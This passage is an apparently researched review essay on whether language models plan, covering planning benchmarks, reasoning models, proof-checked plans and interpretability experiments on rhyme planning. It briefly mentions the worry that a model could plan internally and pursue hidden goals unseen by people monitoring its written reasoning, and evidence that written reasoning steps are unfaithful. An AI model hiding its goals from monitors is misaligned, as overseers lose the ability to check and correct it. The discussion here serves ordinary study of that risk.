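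Newer models show a similar decline as problems get harder. *PetriBench*, from September 2026, tests whether models can reason about systems whose state keeps changing. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 97% on easy questions and 77% on hard ones in one part of the benchmark, and 89.8% and 50.5% in another.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., October 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks written in ordinary English and checked every action against a hidden PDDL version. When the model had to submit a complete plan, the best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When the model acted step by step through tools, and a single impossible action ended the attempt, the best set-up solved 40%.

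The second version should have been no harder, since an agent could read the whole task, write the same plan as before, and carry it out. But the agents mostly acted without checking the current state, and most failures came from an action whose preconditions did not hold. This supports Kambhampati's warning about confusing acting with planning. The best current models might do considerably better, because one of the four models tested was the old and small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and results differed more between models than between prompting methods.

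The same study included ten unsolvable tasks, which the systems recognized as unsolvable in under 10% of attempts. Recognizing that a goal is impossible, like proving that a plan is the shortest, requires a conclusion about every possible plan. Progress since 2024 has been greatest in finding one valid plan, which doesn't require such a conclusion.

### From approximate retrieval to approximate reasoning

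Kambhampati's group did not treat o1 as a refutation of his critique. Valmeekam and colleagues called earlier models approximate retrievers, but they called o1 an "approximate reasoner" and put it in a new class, large reasoning models. OpenAI had kept o1's design secret, so the group could only guess how it worked. Their best guess was that o1 had learned to choose among possible chains of steps, somewhat as AlphaGo learned to choose moves in Go.

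This keeps the original thesis true of the models it was about, but narrows it. DeepSeek-R1, whose makers published their method, is a transformer like GPT-4 and differs mainly in its training. So one can no longer argue that this kind of network cannot plan, only that predicting text, followed by the usual training to be helpful, did not teach the models of 2022 to 2024 to plan reliably. That is a useful finding about how the ability arises, but it gives little reason to think that current systems lack it.

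*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) makes a better argument for continuity. During DeepSeek-R1's training, the model writes steps and an answer, a program checks the answer, and the result is used to adjust the model's parameters. *Position* describes this as "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters". On this view, reinforcement learning moves the LLM-Modulo loop from use into training.

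If so, the group was right that outside verification was what was missing. But Gemini 3.1 Pro solved its 245 tasks without a verifier's help, since VAL only graded the finished plans. An ability learned through checked practice is still the model's own. Reasoning models still can't guarantee that their plans are correct, though. A classical planner that runs out of time returns nothing, whereas a model can return a plan that looks finished but is wrong.

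Kambhampati and colleagues also object to calling the steps that reasoning models write "reasoning" or "thinking". They accept that the steps improve the answers, but argue that these words lead readers to assume that the steps show how the model reached its answer and that sensible steps mean a correct answer. For instance, they see no reason to believe that anything like a sudden insight has taken place when DeepSeek-R1 writes "aha".

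In their main experiment, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (*Beyond Semantics*, 2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example included a record of how A\*, a standard search algorithm, had explored the maze, followed by the path. The team could therefore check every intermediate step with a program, which is almost impossible with the rambling English of a commercial model.

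Models trained on correct search records often found a correct path after writing an invalid record. The team then paired each maze with the search record of a different maze. Models trained on these mismatched records did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Further reinforcement learning produced more correct paths without consistently making the steps more valid. Harder mazes did not lead to longer records, which counts against the idea that a model writes more because it is working harder.

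These results are good evidence that a model's intermediate steps can be useful without being a true account of anything. They don't show that the models were failing to plan, because a path from start to goal is valid whatever the model wrote before it. It is also uncertain how closely small models trained on mazes resemble large ones. Length did increase with difficulty for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote far more on tasks with random names than on the same tasks with ordinary names.

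*State over Tokens* (December 2025) takes a middle position. It argues that the written steps are an important part of the process that produces the answer, and that people can sometimes read them as a logical argument, but that they don't faithfully explain the computation. Kambhampati and colleagues could agree with most of this, since their objection is only about what a reader can learn from the steps. Anyone deciding whether to trust a plan should therefore check the plan itself, however convincing the steps look.

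### Plans that come with a check

By late 2026 researchers were using models to write programs that plan, along with proofs that the programs work. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol to write a single program that would solve every task in a domain. The model had to use Lean, a language for both programming and mathematical proof, and prove that the program always returns a valid plan. It succeeded in 12 of 13 domains. Earlier automatic proofs of this kind had covered only simple cases, such as clearing a single block in Blocksworld.

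This gives the guarantee Kambhampati's group found missing in o1, and it comes from an external verifier, as the group said it should. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. The guarantee also depends on people having correctly described which tasks belong to the domain. But the checker could only accept or reject the proof. GPT-5.6-Sol supplied the strategy and the argument that it always works, a much larger contribution than the rough suggestions the group expected from language models in 2024.

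Ordinary software rarely comes with a proof, but it has weaker checks. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, described a very long agent task in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Anthropic's Claude converted about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

Rust's compiler rejects code whose parts do not fit together and catches many memory errors, but it does not check whether a program does what its users want. That is easier to check in a conversion than in new software, because the old program already shows the right behaviour, and tests of that behaviour can run on the new version too. Such tests are sound only for the cases they cover. A failed test does little harm, since the agent can change the code and try again. The Bun conversion is therefore strong evidence that a supervised agent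 can finish a very long task where good checks exist, but much weaker evidence of how well it would plan without them.

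## Planning ahead inside the network: the rhyming experiments

Planning can also mean choosing a later word before writing the words that lead up to it. This would not be visible in the text, so researchers look for it in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes each token.

Rhyming verse is a good test of whether a model plans ahead, because the last word of a line has to rhyme with the line before. A model could improvise the line and find a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it. Which of these it does also matters for oversight. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, warn that a model able to plan without writing the plan down could pursue hidden goals unnoticed by people who monitor its written reasoning.

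### What counts as latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen call this latent planning and set two conditions for it, forward planning and backward planning. In forward planning, the model internally represents a future word or idea, and that representation causes the model to produce it at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the planned word or idea.

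Their simplest example is "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The article comes before the noun but depends on it. A model that writes "an" because "accountant" is coming meets both conditions.

Earlier studies often looked only for the future word. Researchers trained a probe, a small program that tries to predict the model's later output from its current activations, and some took success as a sign of planning. But finding "accountant" in the activations before the model writes "a" or "an" doesn't show that the noun affects the choice of article. The model might write "a" every time because "a" is more common. The smallest models in the study, from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, did that, although they often produced the right noun when given the right article.

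The better test is to remove the representation of "accountant" from the activations, and doing so made "an" less likely. Strengthening it fivefold made "an" much more likely in cases a model had got wrong. Without this intervention, the version with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training) got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

A representation can cause a later word without backward planning. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was called, so the representation did not affect the choice of the word leading up to "Austin".

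Hanna and Ameisen also repeated an earlier kind of probing experiment, in which a model continues a story by introducing an animal. For some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the last token of the prompt. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the other animal in under 10% of cases, and usually the animal did not change at all. The model therefore mostly did not depend on the information the probe had found at that token.

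### The rabbit experiment

Activations are hard to interpret because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a substitute for part of its network. The substitute uses 30 million features, most of them inactive at any moment. A feature often corresponds to something a person can recognize, such as the word "rabbit" or a phrase that introduces a comparison.

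For a given prompt, the team drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the output. The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, they turned features up or down in Claude itself and recorded what changed.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan. They expected to find one set of features making the last word rhyme and another making it fit the meaning, with the two combining only at the end of the line.

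The graph traced "rabbit" back to features active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the line ended in "green" and still made sense, though it no longer rhymed.

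They then tried the same kind of change at each token in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green". It affected the last word only when they made it at the line break, several words before the rhyme, which is good evidence of forward planning.

The evidence for backward planning comes from the word "like". In the attribution graph for that word, the "rabbit" features strengthened features for comparisons, which led to "like a starving rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the ending to "habit" and also changed the words before it to fit. One such line was "His hunger was a powerful habit", which contains no comparison.

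To see whether this worked in other poems, Lindsey and colleagues added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. Claude ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. After a line about boxes of books, for instance, it wrote "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit".

This shows that Claude can usually write towards a word that someone else has chosen, but not how often it chooses one itself. The team found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They suggest that their set of features may not have included the planned words, or that Claude may not always plan. They also say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. They present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, with no guarantee that it is common.

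### Tests on open models

Outside researchers cannot examine Claude's activations, so they turned to open models, which anyone can download. Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 of these, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in *What's the Plan?* (2026). They compared a model's average activations on lines ending in one sound, such as "-ing", with those on lines ending in another, such as "-ight". They then steered the model by adding the difference to its activations at a single token.

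Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. In most of them, the steered model produced the new rhyme about as often as it normally rhymed at all. For example, the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 had followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

This result alone does not distinguish planning from improvisation. A model that picks its rhyme at the last moment also has to look back at the word it must rhyme with, so changing its internal representation of that word would change the rhyme. The important question is whether the model chooses the words in between to lead up to the rhyme.

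Maar and colleagues tested this by deleting the first line and the final word of the second, then asking the model to fill in that word. If the remaining words led up to the rhyme, the model should produce the right rhyme sound more often than by chance. All the models did, though the effect was weaker in small ones. The researchers conclude that this kind of planning is universal, starting from 1 billion parameters.

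Hanna and Ameisen reached a less favourable result with Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 985 opening lines. The largest model normally rhymed about 60% of the time, and steering moved it to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original second line and the one written under steering, then asked the steered model to finish each. It was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme either way, so the words written under steering had done little to make that rhyme more likely.

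Their attribution graphs suggest why. A Qwen-3 model shows little sign of a plan when it starts the second line. Features that recognize the approaching end of the line then direct the model back to the first line for the sound to match. In a few couplets, the 14-billion-parameter version prepared a specific word slightly earlier, with a feature for "night" active before it wrote "in the night".

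Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen-3 models, so the disagreement probably comes from the tests and can't be explained by model size. With the first line deleted, even a slight preference for the right sound is detectable. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model still had access to the first line and was being steered, two strong influences that could hide a slight preference. Together, the results suggest that the words in between help a little but that these models don't rely on them much.

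### The line break

Claude's plan for the rhyme was at the line break, but most open models have no comparable plan there. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line-break token had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked at this token more closely in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They used pairs of opening lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activations at one token from one version into the other, a technique called activation patching, and counted how often the second line switched to the other rhyme. The table gives the results of patching every layer in the two largest models in each family.

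| Model | Switched after patching the last word | Switched after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B used the line break. Patching its most effective layer redirected 63% of the rhymes, but the test used only five pairs of lines, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%. The rhyme information moves from the last word to the line break about halfway through the network, and five components carry out most of that transfer.

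In the largest model of every family, however, a probe could predict the coming rhyme word much better from activations at the line break than from those at the next token. Llama-3.1 70B therefore carried information about the rhyme at the line break but made almost no use of it there, which supports Hanna and Ameisen's objection to relying on probes. In ordinary prose, the probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequency.

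Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the Claude result on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering affected the rhyme only at the end of the prompt, usually at the last token before the rhyming word. Steering at the line break changed only the next word. When Jacopin steered Gemma 2 2B toward "around" at the line break, the new line began with that word in 703 of 720 attempts. One such line, "Around the town, she went about", still ended with the poem's original rhyme.

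Jacopin had selected features by the words they directly promote. This method tends to find features that make a model say a word immediately, and could miss a plan stored in another form. A final experiment on Gemma 2 2B avoided the problem by patching in the whole line break from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines with patching and 4 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Jacopin concludes that the tests did not recover a plan at the line break, but does not claim that they refute one.

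### Model size or method

Model size explains some of this. Jacopin's models are, by that paper's estimate, a hundred to a thousand times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and rhyme planning was stronger in the larger Qwen-3 models. In Gemma-3, the line break had no effect at 12 billion parameters but a large effect at 27 billion.

But size cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1 70B is far larger than Gemma-3 27B and did not use the line break, while steering worked in Gemma 2 9B, which is smaller than both. Something about how Google designed or trained the Gemma models must also matter, and Ma and Rui leave open what it is.

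Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning creates more pressure to plan than ordinary training does, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. In ordinary training, a model that fails to prepare for "accountant" still gets the correct "an" from the training text, so the mistake has little effect.

Method matters at least as much, because these studies did not all test the same thing. A model could write towards a rhyme without storing its plan at the line break, by looking back at the last word of the first line while writing each word of the second. The patching experiments counted only the final rhyme, so they provide little evidence about backward planning.

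Planning a sound also differs from planning a word. Claude had features for the word "rabbit" itself. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer models towards the specific word "light" or "night", the word's probability changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Most open models seem to keep track of the required sound and choose the word late.

Newer work extends the original finding to a larger model, though with weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, from May 2026, presents a method for turning activations into readable text. One language model describes an activation, another reconstructs the activation from the description, and training rewards the pair when the reconstruction closely matches the original. The method produced descriptions of a plan to end with "rabbit" when it was applied to Claude Opus 4.6 completing a couplet.

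Hanna and Ameisen consider reading a plan out of the activations insufficient evidence without an intervention. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach reports that editing the descriptions changed the model's output in specific examples, but that the descriptions can contain false claims. Larger Claude models probably plan rhymes too, since the much smaller Haiku did, but it is still unknown how often they do so or how far ahead.

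### Rhymes and classical planning

Maar and colleagues accept that Kambhampati's constant-time argument also applies to planning inside the network. They reply that a model can still plan in a simpler way, by rules of thumb, much as people prepare their next few words while speaking despite being poor planners in general. The rabbit experiment supports this reply, since a fixed amount of computation per token is enough to choose a rhyme, even if it is not enough to solve every planning problem.

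Choosing a rhyme and writing towards it is goal-directed, but it involves little of what makes classical planning hard. In Blocksworld, a planner has to find an order in which the steps don't undo one another. In a couplet, the model only needs a suitable ending and a phrase that leads to it, and nearly any opening words can lead to "rabbit", even if the line is clumsy. Claude did have two candidate endings active at once, but none of these studies found a model comparing different sequences of steps or working out what each would rule out.

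A model could plan every rhyme and still fail PlanBench, because writing a couplet doesn't test the abilities that PlanBench measures. The rhyming experiments therefore neither refute nor confirm the PlanBench findings.

The experiments are also compatible with much of the retrieval thesis. "Rabbit" goes with "carrot" and rhymes with "grab it", so a model could find it by association alone. The lines ending in "green" are harder to explain as recall, because Claude had to fit in a word that the poem did not call for. The experiments do rule out the cruder idea that a model that writes one token at a time can never represent a later word before reaching it, but Kambhampati's argument about planning does not depend on that idea.
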